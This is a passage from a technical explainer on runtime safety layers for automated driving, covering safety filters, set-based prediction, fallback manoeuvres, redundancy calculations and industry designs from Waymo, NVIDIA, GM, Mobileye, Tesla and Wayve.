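In the example with braking capped at 3.5 m/s², the filter would change the planned acceleration from +1 m/s² to −0.14 m/s², while the stored fallback brakes at the full 3.5 m/s². If the car ahead held its speed, the filter would brake at just under 0.9 m/s² in the following cycles, then brake less as the two cars' speeds converged.

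The filter takes new constraints in each cycle, so they can change while the vehicle moves, whereas designers derive a barrier function for a particular safe set. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) use this property on a 23-tonne construction machine that bends in the middle. They point out that a filter that corrects only the next command can be short-sighted, too cautious or prone to oscillation. Correcting the commands over the whole prediction horizon reduces these problems, but the machine may still drift off its intended path after an intervention because such filters compare only commands.

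Their own filter also penalises the distance between each half of the loader and the path the loader would have taken without the filter. In simulation, the loader avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to that path than it did with existing filters. The complete system also ran in real time on a real loader. The filter updates four times a second and predicts the loader's motion with a simple model, so a safety margin has to cover that model's errors.

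### Predicting every legal movement

The discussion so far has assumed that the car ahead can only brake. On a real road, it could also accelerate or change lanes, and the mediator can't determine in advance which it will do. Planners usually work with the most likely movement. Set-based prediction instead computes, for each future moment, a region that contains every position a road user could reach while driving legally.

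In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) calculate these regions from models of motion and formalised traffic rules. Their software, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, covers full acceleration, full braking and arbitrary lane changes. Once a road user breaks a rule, the software stops assuming they will obey it, so their region grows and the automated car has less space to drive in.

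The regions also grow quickly with time. If the car in the example can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 5 m/s², its rear bumper could be anywhere in a stretch of 6.5 m after one second and of 26 m after two. Most plans that look several seconds ahead would overlap one of these regions, so a mediator that checked whole plans would reject far too many. The fallback solves this because only a short part of the plan has to be safe against every legal movement. By the time the automated car needs the next part, it has new measurements and the regions start small again.

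Like RSS, Koschi and Althoff's method allows for hidden road users, which can make a car drive very cautiously. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* reduces this caution by using what the car saw earlier. If a stretch of road was visibly empty one second before a lorry hid it, a vehicle limited to 14 m/s can have moved at most 14 m into it by then.

The time needed for these calculations varies with the number of road users. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore start with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer and refine it while computing time remains. If time runs out, the mediator may reject a safe plan but doesn't accept an unsafe one.

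### Online verification in a BMW

Pek and Althoff combined set-based prediction with fallback manoeuvres and tested the combination in a BMW 7 Series. Their mediator searches for the time-to-react, the last moment in the plan from which it can still guarantee a collision-free fallback. The car may follow the plan until then. In the car-following example, where the following car brakes at 8 m/s², the time-to-react is a little over 1.4 seconds, even if the car ahead starts braking immediately.

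The fallback can be a swerve as well as a stop. The time needed to move sideways by a distance d with lateral acceleration a, after a steering delay δ, is

t = √(2d / a) + δ

With the test car's values (a 3.5 m lane, 8 m/s² and a 0.3-second delay), this is 1.24 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s would need a 12 m gap to swerve around the braking car in the example, and a 42 m gap to stop behind it with the test car's maximum braking of 4 m/s² and the same delay. A swerve can therefore start much later, but only if the neighbouring lane is free of everything that could legally enter it.

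The software computes a fallback quickly by planning the forward motion first and the sideways motion second. Each is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can find the best solution efficiently. Slack variables make the braking smoother, but they apply only to the comfort limits. The physical limits and the distances to other road users remain hard constraints.

In 127 driving experiments, the car avoided every collision. Three of them illustrate the range:

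- A deliberately malicious planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side while a foam car stood in the lane. The mediator let the car accelerate to about 10 m/s and then stopped it directly in front of the obstacle.
- A simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard. The car swerved onto the hard shoulder with a lateral acceleration of 4.1 m/s².
- A foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane, and the software treated it as stepping out too late for the car to brake. The car swerved into the next lane at 4.8 m/s², the highest lateral acceleration in the experiments.

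The test with the malicious planner is the most informative because it supports the claim that safety doesn't depend on the planner. But the cut-in vehicle existed only in the car's software, and the researchers chose when the pedestrian would appear to step out, so the experiments tested planning and control more than perception.

Pek and Althoff measured false interventions separately, on a 17 km route near Munich in March 2019. A human drove, and the software later checked whether it would have accepted the driver's inputs. They report the drive with the most rejections. The software accepted 6,056 of 6,157 inputs and rejected 101, or 1.64%. Their percentages correspond to the following counts:

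| Reason for the rejection | Cases | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | Justified |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | False intervention |
| Solver failed to find a fallback | 14 | False intervention |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | False intervention |

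False interventions made up 0.87% of all checks, or about 12 seconds of an average 23-minute drive. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. It is debatable whether uncertainty justifies an intervention, since many of those 18 situations may have been harmless. Counting all 18 as false raises the rate to 1.2%. The largest group of false interventions would disappear if the prediction included right of way, but the guarantee would then also depend on other drivers giving way.

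Because nothing intervened during the drive, the study could not show how other drivers would react when a car suddenly slows down. It does show that the calculation is fast enough, taking about 36 milliseconds on average for the prediction and the fallback together.

The guarantee covers legal behaviour by other road users. If another driver does something illegal that the prediction has not yet allowed for, the car may crash, though Pek and Althoff argue that the other driver could then be proved at fault. They criticise RSS, which offers a similar assurance, for assuming that others follow common-sense rules and for lacking a formal specification to check trajectories against.

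### SafetyNet on the streets of San Francisco

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a looser design that reached public roads in 2021. A team at Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, trained a neural network on 300 hours of expert human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The network receives the positions of other road users, a detailed map and the route, and outputs a trajectory.

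A rule-based layer checks each trajectory and rejects those that exceed limits on acceleration, curvature or jerk, leave the drivable surface, run a red light or stop sign, or violate another vehicle's right of way. It also rejects a trajectory that overlaps with the predicted position of another road user or gets too close to one. The layer then generates alternatives that keep the current speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and executes the one most similar to the network's trajectory.

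Vitelli and colleagues compared the network with and without this layer in a closed-loop simulation based on 80 hours of recorded driving, in which other vehicles could brake to avoid the car. The results, per 1,000 simulated miles, were:

| Event | Network alone | With the fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
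| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The layer intervened most often because the network cut corners or steered too close to large vehicles, whose size it tended to ignore. With the layer in place, even networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few collisions. Without the layer, collisions fell only slowly as training data increased.

In San Francisco, the system then drove more than 150 miles with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. That distance was too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a 150-mile drive would average 0.7 collisions, so a drive without any would be unsurprising. The simulated rate is also far too high for a car without a safety driver.

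The induction proof does not apply to SafetyNet because its layer checks one predicted path for each road user instead of every legal movement, and it doesn't require an accepted trajectory to leave a fallback available. Vitelli and colleagues describe a resulting failure in simulation, where the layer accepted a trajectory that brought the car close to the dividing line. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. An online verifier would have checked for that speed change before accepting the trajectory, but it would also have rejected more trajectories.

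Later mediators still separate the learned driver from a small set of explicit rules. For example, in 2026 Patiño Idarraga and colleagues fitted TransFuser v6 with a guard that corrects the next command instead of selecting a different trajectory.

### Simplex-Drive and race tracks

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies Simplex to lane changes. In its system, Simplex-Drive, the high-performance controller is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The baseline controller chooses a velocity outside the velocity obstacles, which are the sets of velocities that would lead to a collision with another vehicle. A verified module switches between the two controllers, and the paper includes a formal proof that the whole system is correct.

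In simulated dense traffic, Simplex-Drive remained safe without losing performance, even when the learned policy made unsafe choices. Basic velocity obstacles assume that other vehicles keep their current velocity. A proof that relies on such an assumption gives a weaker guarantee than one that covers every legal movement, even if both are mathematically correct.

The switching rule is harder to get right in racing because a fast car spends much of its time near the limit. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) found that small disturbances often triggered their earlier monitor, and that the cautious fallback then disrupted the driving. Their improved monitor runs two checks on a neural network's commands in a racing simulator. One uses conditions proved in advance to test whether the car can still reach its next waypoint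 at the right speed. The other predicts the area the car could occupy over a short period and compares it with obstacles and the track edge.

If only the waypoint check fails, the network stays in control while the software records a state the car could return to. If the collision check fails, the fallback takes over and steers towards that state. Leaving the network in control after a failed waypoint check avoids many needless interventions but weakens the guarantee, because the collision check covers only a limited time and passing it doesn't ensure that a safe fallback exists afterwards. The method also finds return states by sampling nearby commands, which may miss the safe ones.

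Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture*, address the same problem without relaxing the requirement. They first verify a recoverable region for the baseline, which is usually smaller than the true one. When the high-performance controller is about to leave this region, the software tries to prove that the baseline could also recover from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the state to the region and does not switch to the baseline. If it fails, a repair procedure tries to patch the baseline so that it can handle the state. They used the method to generate a verified switching system for autonomous driving on a race track. The method suits a track well because the car passes similar states on every lap, so the software can reuse earlier proofs.

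### Handing control back to the planner

A mediator that replaces rejected plans needs a rule for returning control to the planner. In the basic algorithm, the planner regains control as soon as one of its plans passes. Suppose braking is capped at 3.5 m/s² and the planner in the car-following example keeps requesting +1 m/s² while the car ahead holds its speed. The first request fails, so the car brakes for one cycle. The car is then slow enough for the next request to pass, but the one after that fails. In the first second, the mediator rejects four of ten requests, and the command switches seven times between −3.5 and +1 m/s².

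These repeated overrides, called chattering, wear out the actuators. A jerk limit in a lower layer would smooth the commands but weaken the fallback.

One remedy is hysteresis, which requires a larger margin for the planner to regain control than to keep it. If the planner regained control only when its plan passed the check with at least 5 m to spare, the car in the example would brake for 0.4 seconds and then accelerate for 0.6 seconds before the next rejection. Control would still switch back and forth, only more slowly, because the planner still plans to drive faster than the gap allows. A smaller correction, like those a predictive safety filter makes, would suit this case better.

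Another remedy is to keep the vehicle in the fallback for a minimum time. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robot's high-performance controller regains control only when the robot is both safe and stable, and a waiting period can help ensure stability. On a road, however, if the car in the example had to brake at 3.5 m/s² for at least two seconds, it would slow from 20 to 13 m/s and fall behind the traffic it was following.

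Blending avoids sudden switches by mixing the two commands:

u* = (1 − σ)u + σb(x)

Here b(x) is the baseline's command in state x, and the weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the car approaches danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the planner steers left around an obstacle and the baseline steers right, an equal mixture steers straight at it. The mixture therefore needs its own safety proof, even if each controller is safe alone.

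Jäger and colleagues instead keep the switch and use several baseline controllers. Each can recover from different states, so together they allow the learned controller more freedom than any one of them would. They do the demanding calculations in advance and select the relevant results while the robot is moving. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. In tests that included a real wheeled robot following a path, the system remained safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a network trained by imitation was in control. The robot's task involved far fewer uncertainties than city traffic.

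A wider choice of fallbacks also lets a mediator accept more plans. In the car-following example, the plan that fails by 0.7 m with gentle braking would pass if the mediator could rely on swerving into an empty neighbouring lane. But each additional fallback needs its own verification, and a swerve demands more from perception and tyre grip than a stop does. A car can also remain safe but fail to reach its destination, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates whether a command leaves the rest of the trip feasible.

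## Combining several layers in one vehicle

A car can contain several safety layers, such as a fallback check on trajectories, a distance rule for accelerations and fixed limits near the actuators. The layers can run in series, with each receiving the output of the one before it. In parallel, several layers or complete driving systems assess the same situation, and an arbiter selects or combines their outputs.

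### Layers in series

With the parameters used earlier, the three mediators respond differently to the planner's request for +1 m/s² in the car-following example. The basic Safety Force Field rule accepts it, the barrier function for the 1.8-second gap permits at most −0.28 m/s², and RSS requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder. Each sets only an upper limit on acceleration, so a car that meets the RSS limit meets all three, and the order of the layers makes no difference.

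The order of layers matters when they restrict a command in opposite directions. Suppose a layer that limits braking to 3.5 m/s², the adaptive cruise control limit, comes after RSS. If this layer clips commands, the car brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² assumed in RSS. If it discards commands outside its range, as openpilot's firmware does on Ford cars, it blocks the braking command altogether. If the order is reversed, the full RSS command reaches the brakes, but no later layer limits the braking if RSS responds to an obstacle that doesn't exist.

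A guarantee from one layer therefore holds only if every later layer preserves it. Here, the designer can restore the RSS guarantee by calculating the safe distance using the braking that the last layer permits. Lowering b_r from 4 to 3.5 m/s² increases the required gap from 51.3 m to 59.2 m, so RSS intervenes earlier.

Steering and braking layers also rely on the same limited tyre grip. If one layer requests braking at 8 m/s² and another requests a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s², the tyres have to deliver √(8² + 6²) = 10 m/s². Suppose they can deliver only 8 m/s², and a third layer scales both requests down by the same factor. The car then brakes at 6.4 m/s² and accelerates sideways at 4.8 m/s², so it performs neither manoeuvre as calculated.

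### A lane rule against a collision rule

Take the earlier case of a car travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead, too close to stop at 8 m/s² but far enough away to swerve 2 m sideways. One layer keeps the car within 0.8 m of the lane centre, and another forbids collisions. No available action satisfies both layers:

| Manoeuvre | Distance from lane centre | Neighbouring lane empty | Car approaching in that lane at 15 m/s |
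|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 0 m | Hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s |
| Swerve | 2 m | No collision | Head-on collision at up to 35 m/s |

In a series arrangement with the lane limit last, that limit would cut the swerve short at 0.8 m, and the car would hit the obstacle. An arbiter avoids this by comparing complete manoeuvres. With collisions ranked above lane-keeping, it could proceed as follows:

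1. Keep the manoeuvres with the least severe collision, or with none.
2. Among these, keep the ones that break the lane rule least.
3. If several remain, execute the one closest to the planner's proposal.

If the neighbouring lane is empty, only the swerve passes step 1, so the arbiter suspends the lane limit. If a car is approaching in that lane, both manoeuvres end in a collision, and the arbiter selects braking because the impact would be much less severe.

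The arbiter also has to decide when to restore the lane limit. Restoring it while the car is still beside the obstacle could steer the car into the obstacle. A false detection would make the car cross the line for no reason. Designers can reduce that risk by having the system compare several perception channels before the arbiter acts.

### Parallel channels

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes an architecture that the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed for driverless cars. It has four subsystems. The primary system drives, the monitoring system checks its output, the fallback system provides an alternative, and the decision system selects which output the car executes. The architecture is meant to keep the car driving safely after one subsystem fails.

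A monitor that uses the primary system's perception cannot detect an object that this perception has missed, so many designs give the monitor its own. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several of these architectures. A monitor with one separate world model can detect errors in the main channel unless both err at the same time, though false alarms in that model can trigger the fallback unnecessarily. Combining the free space found by both channels reduces these false alarms, but engineers may then develop the two channels too closely together.

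The BMW Personal Pilot L3 is a Level 3 system, which drives without supervision in limited conditions but may ask the driver to take over. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), its "Comfort Channel" plans with combined data from all the sensors, while separate safety constraints each use a single sensor channel. The car switches to a fallback trajectory when its current state violates at least two of these constraints, so one faulty sensor channel cannot trigger the switch alone.

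### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme

Three channels can vote on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake hard. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, points out that a majority is undefined when there are more than two possible answers. If three systems each estimate the course of the lane, no two estimates will match exactly. Averaging them can fail at a fork, just as blending opposite steering commands can.

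In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme (PGF), the primary system predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. The car uses the primary's prediction if it passes the guardian's check and the fallback's if not.

Suppose each system fails with probability ε, independently of the others. For the guardian, a failure is a wrong verdict in either direction. The car then uses a wrong prediction in three cases:

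| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongly accepts | Right or wrong | ε² |
| Wrong | Correctly rejects | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |
| Right | Wrongly rejects | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |

These add up to

3ε² − 2ε³

which is slightly less than 3ε². It is also the probability that at least two of the three systems fail, so PGF is exactly as reliable as a majority vote. If the failure rates differ but none exceeds ε, 3ε² remains an upper bound. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.000003, or one failure in about 333,000 decisions instead of one in 1,000.

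The mediators that replace a rejected plan have the same structure, with the planner as primary and the monitor as guardian. The calculation also shows that their weak point is when the guardian rejects the primary, because the car then relies on a fallback that no other system checks.

### Failures with a shared cause

The factor of 333 depends on independence. Suppose a fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause that makes all three fail together, such as a wrong map. The combined rate is then about

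βε + 3(1 − β)²ε²

With ε = 0.001 and β = 5%, the shared cause contributes 0.00005 and independent failures contribute just under 0.000003. The total failure probability is about 0.000053, only 19 times lower than that of a single system.

More reliable components don't recover the factor lost to shared failures. If each system failed a tenth as often, the combined failure rate would also fall to about a tenth, whereas with independent failures it would fall to a hundredth. At ε = 0.001, the shared term exceeds the independent one when more than about 0.3% of failures have a shared cause.

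In the 2017 paper that introduced RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allowed for dependence between subsystems. They bound the error of a majority of three subsystems by 3cε², both for missed objects and for "ghosts" that don't exist. The factor c is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. In the example, c is about 51. The claim that c is close to 1 is therefore a strong one, and it needs evidence about joint failures as well as about each subsystem alone.

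Mobileye tries to support that claim by developing the systems separately. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives with cameras alone and another that drives with radar and lidar alone. A production car combines both systems. Using separate sensors removes some shared causes of failure, such as a dirty camera, but both systems could still misunderstand the same unusual road layout.

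A simpler rule is to brake whenever any channel requests it. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports Mobileye's objection that, with three sensors, this triples unnecessary braking. The table compares the two rules if each sensor has a 0.001 probability of missing a danger and the same probability of a false alarm:

| Rule | Missed danger, independent | Missed danger, 5% shared | Unnecessary braking, independent | Unnecessary braking, 5% shared |
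|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 0.000000001 | 0.000050 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 |
| At least two of three | 0.000003 | 0.000053 | 0.000003 | 0.000053 |

When failures are independent, a vehicle that brakes on any request misses 1/3,000 as many dangers as one that requires a majority vote. If 5% of failures are shared, this advantage almost disappears, but the vehicle still brakes unnecessarily about 55 times as often. These figures assume that all sensors have equal error rates. Braking on any request may still make sense when one sensor is much better than the others at detecting a particular danger.

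### Designs from Waymo, NVIDIA, GM and Mobileye

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls an independent validation layer "non-negotiable" for scaling up Level 4 driving. This AI-based layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" to check every trajectory from the driving model against physical limits and traffic law. It acts as a backstop if a trajectory violates a limit or risks a collision.

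The validation layer is separate from the driving model, but the two may not fail independently. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one foundation model that combines sensor data, generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. The smaller models in the car have the same structure. If the shared part misses a pedestrian, the trajectory and the validation signal can both be wrong. The size of this risk depends on what other information the validation layer receives.

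NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software has two stacks that can each plan the car's motion. According to NVIDIA, one is an end-to-end stack running Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model that processes images and language and outputs driving actions. This stack does the core driving. The other is a safety-certified classical stack with its own perception and planning, which NVIDIA describes as a parallel source of redundancy and guardrails. The first car to use the software is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it works at "Level 2++" and a driver still supervises.

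A third component chooses between the stacks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts. Stellar Moments' *jensen huang ces 2026 keynote*, a secondhand summary, adds that the evaluator gives control to Alpamayo when confidence is high and to the classical stack when it is low. If that is accurate, safety depends heavily on how the evaluator measures confidence, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. The classical stack's separate perception helps in that case only if the evaluator detects that it conflicts with Alpamayo's output.

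*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the guardrails around GM's learned planner, which act directly on trajectories and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, argues that adding guardrails to an end-to-end network without readable intermediate outputs makes it safer but leaves it hard to inspect and validate. GM's network therefore outputs a list of tracked objects and a map along with the trajectory. The guardrails can use these outputs, and engineers can use them to tell whether a bad plan came from a missed object or a poor decision. But the tracks, the map and the trajectory all come from shared encoders, so an object lost in the encoders can be missing from both the plan and the guardrails' check.

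Mobileye divides the system further, into separate components for sensing, planning and acting. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as a set of safety principles that the system doesn't need to learn. Driving Vision News reports that Mobileye uses RSS against planning errors and PGF against rare perception failures that are hard to reproduce. Conventional safety engineering handles hardware faults and software bugs. Mobileye also has a network that outputs control commands directly, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz treat it as one redundant component with a fairly high failure rate. The certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 in March 2026.

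Of these designs, Mobileye's and NVIDIA's have the clearest claim to independent perception. Waymo's and GM's shared models avoid the problem of a checker with weaker perception than the planner, which would reject good plans whenever it failed to recognise something the planner had identified correctly.

### Whether the checker should be rule-based or learned

Waymo's checker is AI-based, while GM's guardrails are analytical. Engineers still disagree about which approach is better. Rule-based checkers are easier to prove correct and test, and they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the planner.

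Rules cover only the situations their designers anticipated. If a police officer directs traffic into the oncoming lane, a strict lane rule rejects the correct manoeuvre. A learned checker could recognise the officer's gesture and accept the plan. The same flexibility could also lead it to accept a dangerous plan, for instance if it mistakes a pedestrian's wave for an instruction.

Rule-based and learned checkers overlap. Almost every rule-based checker depends on learned perception, and a learned checker can include fixed limits. Waymo, for example, mentions "hard physics-based constraints" in its description.

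The choice between a learned and a rule-based checker depends mainly on what share of the unsafe plans from the vehicle's own planner each one misses. Suppose a learned checker misses 1% of the unsafe plans in a general test set but 10% of those from the vehicle's planner, which was trained on similar data. A rule-based checker that misses 5% in both cases would do five times worse on the test set but let through half as many unsafe plans on the road. If the learned checker missed only 2% of the planner's unsafe plans, it would be the safer choice. Engineers also need to compare how often each checker rejects safe plans, since either could catch every unsafe plan by rejecting everything.

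### The case for keeping safety inside one model

Tesla and Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, put most of the driving task into one end-to-end network. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that hybrids of rules and learning often "get the worst of both worlds" or only add cost and complexity. Wayve wants an architecture that is both "safe by design" and driven by data end to end, and Kendall doesn't claim that more data solves everything.

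Tesla's argument is more detailed. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) uses a puddle example like the one described earlier, in which the oncoming lane is empty. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argues that driving consists of many such value judgements and that nobody can write them all down. In another example, a car ahead spins on a slippery road. The Tesla brakes while the other car is still moving out of its path, before the other car hits a barrier and bounces back. The network requested about 4 m/s² of braking, according to *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025).

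Elluswamy also argues that separating perception from planning loses information. For example, a list of objects may not convey how uncertain the perception was, whereas a single network can use every detail until it makes the final decision. A single network also takes a predictable time to run, while software with many branches may respond late. Elluswamy points out that the same network can also output detected objects, a 3D reconstruction and explanations in words, which engineers can inspect when something goes wrong.

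A mediator that makes an early network safer could make a much better one less safe, if sudden unnecessary braking causes enough harm. Suppose a mediator catches every unsafe plan but also rejects one in 1,000 safe ones. If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, about half of its interventions are justified. If the network improves until only one plan in 100,000 is unsafe, there are about 100 false interventions for every justified one. The mediator still makes the improved network safer if an unsafe plan does more than 100 times as much harm as a false intervention, which is plausible if the unsafe plan would cause a fatal crash and the false intervention only a brief slowdown.

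The puddle example is a valid objection to a strict lane rule, though a rulebook could allow a car to cross the line when the other lane is empty. The spinning car example shows the value of a learned planner, but it isn't an argument against a mediator, because RSS and barrier functions limit how fast a car may approach the one ahead and don't stop the planner from braking earlier.

For redundancy, the computer in each Tesla has two chips with separate power supplies, and each chip runs a copy of the network. The copies cross-check each other, and one chip can drive if the other fails. This protects against hardware faults, but identical networks with the same input make the same mistakes. For errors in what the network has learned, β is close to 100%, so the second copy adds almost no protection against them.

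Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz raise two objections to training a single network. The first is that a network that imitates people learns their common mistakes along with good driving. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping fully, so the network tends to learn to do the same. Tesla can reply that it also uses reinforcement learning to correct behaviour, but somebody then has to specify what counts as correct, so part of the problem of writing down values remains.

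The other objection rests on a theorem about combining sensors. In its simplified model, three sensors make independent errors at rate ε, and one of them, representing the camera, is much harder to learn from. Training a network for each sensor and taking a majority vote easily reaches an error of order ε². A single network trained on all the inputs quickly learns to use the easy sensors, then stays at an error of about ε for T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera alone. With ε = 0.001, that is a thousand times as long as learning the camera alone. The theorem identifies a plausible way for joint training to waste redundancy, but it applies to an artificial problem with ±1 variables, so it can't establish how much redundancy Tesla's or Wayve's networks lose.

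### Mediating language-model driving agents

Language models can help with scenes that fixed rules don't cover, but they are often too slow to control the brakes directly. SimLingo, a driving model that reasons in words before acting, takes a median of 521 milliseconds per decision on a powerful desktop graphics processor. A car moving at 20 m/s travels more than 10 m in that time. Designers therefore limit what the language model may output and let faster software carry out and check its decisions.

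*Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes a slow layer that interprets the scene but never issues steering or braking commands. This layer can make the planner more cautious, discourage overtaking or favour giving way. A fast layer handles immediate safety dozens of times a second. Similarly, a vision-language model in Waymo's system can signal that a vehicle is burning, which prompts the Waymo car to turn around or take another route even if the lane is physically clear.

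*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives the language model more influence. The model helps to refine a description of the scene, and a rule-based verifier checks the planner's proposed trajectories against that description. If the verifier rejects them all, the language model chooses a type of recovery manoeuvre and revises it using the verifier's feedback. The acceptance criteria are fixed, so the model cannot approve its own manoeuvre, but it can still affect the result indirectly through the scene description it helped to produce.

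*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) combines outputs instead of accepting or rejecting whole trajectories. It divides control into separate channels for navigation, steering and speed. A small vision-language model proposes tasks, such as passing an obstacle, every five control steps (0.25 seconds). Conventional software connects each proposal to detected objects and calculates the manoeuvre. A task starts only if it applies to the current scene and all the channels it needs are free. It cannot take a channel from another task.

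Each control channel, such as steering or speed, follows one source at a time, so a hand-written skill can control the speed while the driving network steers. A final safety filter checks the combined command against traffic rules and for possible contact with objects, and can brake or limit the speed. In one merge, the network requested full braking, but the skill applied the throttle and kept the network's steering. Most mediators only make a plan more cautious, but this intervention made it less cautious. Its safety depends on the skill's prediction of traffic and on the filter.

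The software also keeps an exception from ending too early. In one test, the car had borrowed the neighbouring lane to pass an obstacle, and the language model stopped proposing the task while the car was still 2.63 m out of position. The software kept the task active until the car had returned to its lane. After a merge, the network has to pass several checks, including an RSS distance check, before it regains full control. It then drives for a trial period of up to two seconds, during which the task can resume control.

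The RSS check uses a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car, and braking of 6 m/s² for the front car. In the car-following example, it requires a gap of 49.8 m, so at 45 m ROSE-Drive would not yet return control to the network after a merge.

Huang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator. The table gives results for AutoMoT, one of their driving networks, on 62 routes, including 18 that they chose because AutoMoT performed poorly on them. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations.

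| Configuration | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT alone | 39 | 83.7 |
| AutoMoT with extra perception and the safety filter | 41 | 87.0 |
| Skills take over all three channels | 41 | 84.5 |
| Decision trees replace the language model's judgements | 50 | 92.1 |
| Control returns without the checks and trial | 55 | 95.2 |
| Full ROSE-Drive | 60 | 99.8 |

With only the extra perception and the filter, the car still had 17 collisions with other vehicles, compared with none for the full system. A final filter can slow a car, but it can't find a gap in traffic or plan a path around an obstacle. Returning control to the planner without the checks led to four collisions, which supports treating that step as a separate safety decision.

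Complete takeover barely improves on the network alone, which seems to support Kendall's warning about hybrids. But this is partly because a rule-based planner supplied any steering or speed the skills lacked. When that planner replaced AutoMoT throughout, only 27 routes succeeded. The comparison shows that discarding good steering from the network hurts performance, though it is weaker evidence about takeovers with a better planner.

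Huang and colleagues ran each configuration once on these 62 routes, which come from a benchmark they used to develop the system. On the benchmark's 138 routes that they held out of development, AutoMoT's success rate was 93.5% with and without ROSE-Drive. Results on harder routes outside development are stronger evidence. Success rose from 73% to 95% on a newer version of the benchmark and from 69% to 95% on one with unusual situations. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes reserved for testing, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 to 52 and SimLingo's from 22 to 47. Even a score of 52 reflects many violations or unfinished routes.

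The system also saves computing time by reusing earlier plans, skipping the driving network on more than 71% of control steps on Longest6. With SimLingo, the median time per decision fell from 521 to 103 milliseconds, but the slowest tenth of decisions took at least 840 milliseconds, up from 660. At 20 m/s, a car would travel 17 m in 840 milliseconds. The simulator paused until it received each command, so the driving scores don't reflect these delays. A real car would need a separate fast layer that could brake before the slower software finished.

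## Training a driving policy with the mediator in place

Most of the mediators described so far correct a planner that has finished training. A designer can also switch the mediator on during training, so that the learner can explore with far fewer crashes and adapt to the corrections it will meet on the road. But reinforcement learning depends on linking each action to its result, and when the mediator corrects an action, the result comes from the corrected action rather than the one the learner chose.

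### Which action to credit

In the car-following example, suppose the policy requests +1 m/s² and the barrier function for the 1.8-second gap changes this to −0.28 m/s². The car brakes gently, and the learner receives a reward r and a new state x′. It can store this experience in several ways:

| What the learner stores | In the example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | (x, +1, r, x′) |
| Executed action | (x, −0.28, r, x′) |
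| Proposed action with a penalty c | (x, +1, r − c, x′) |

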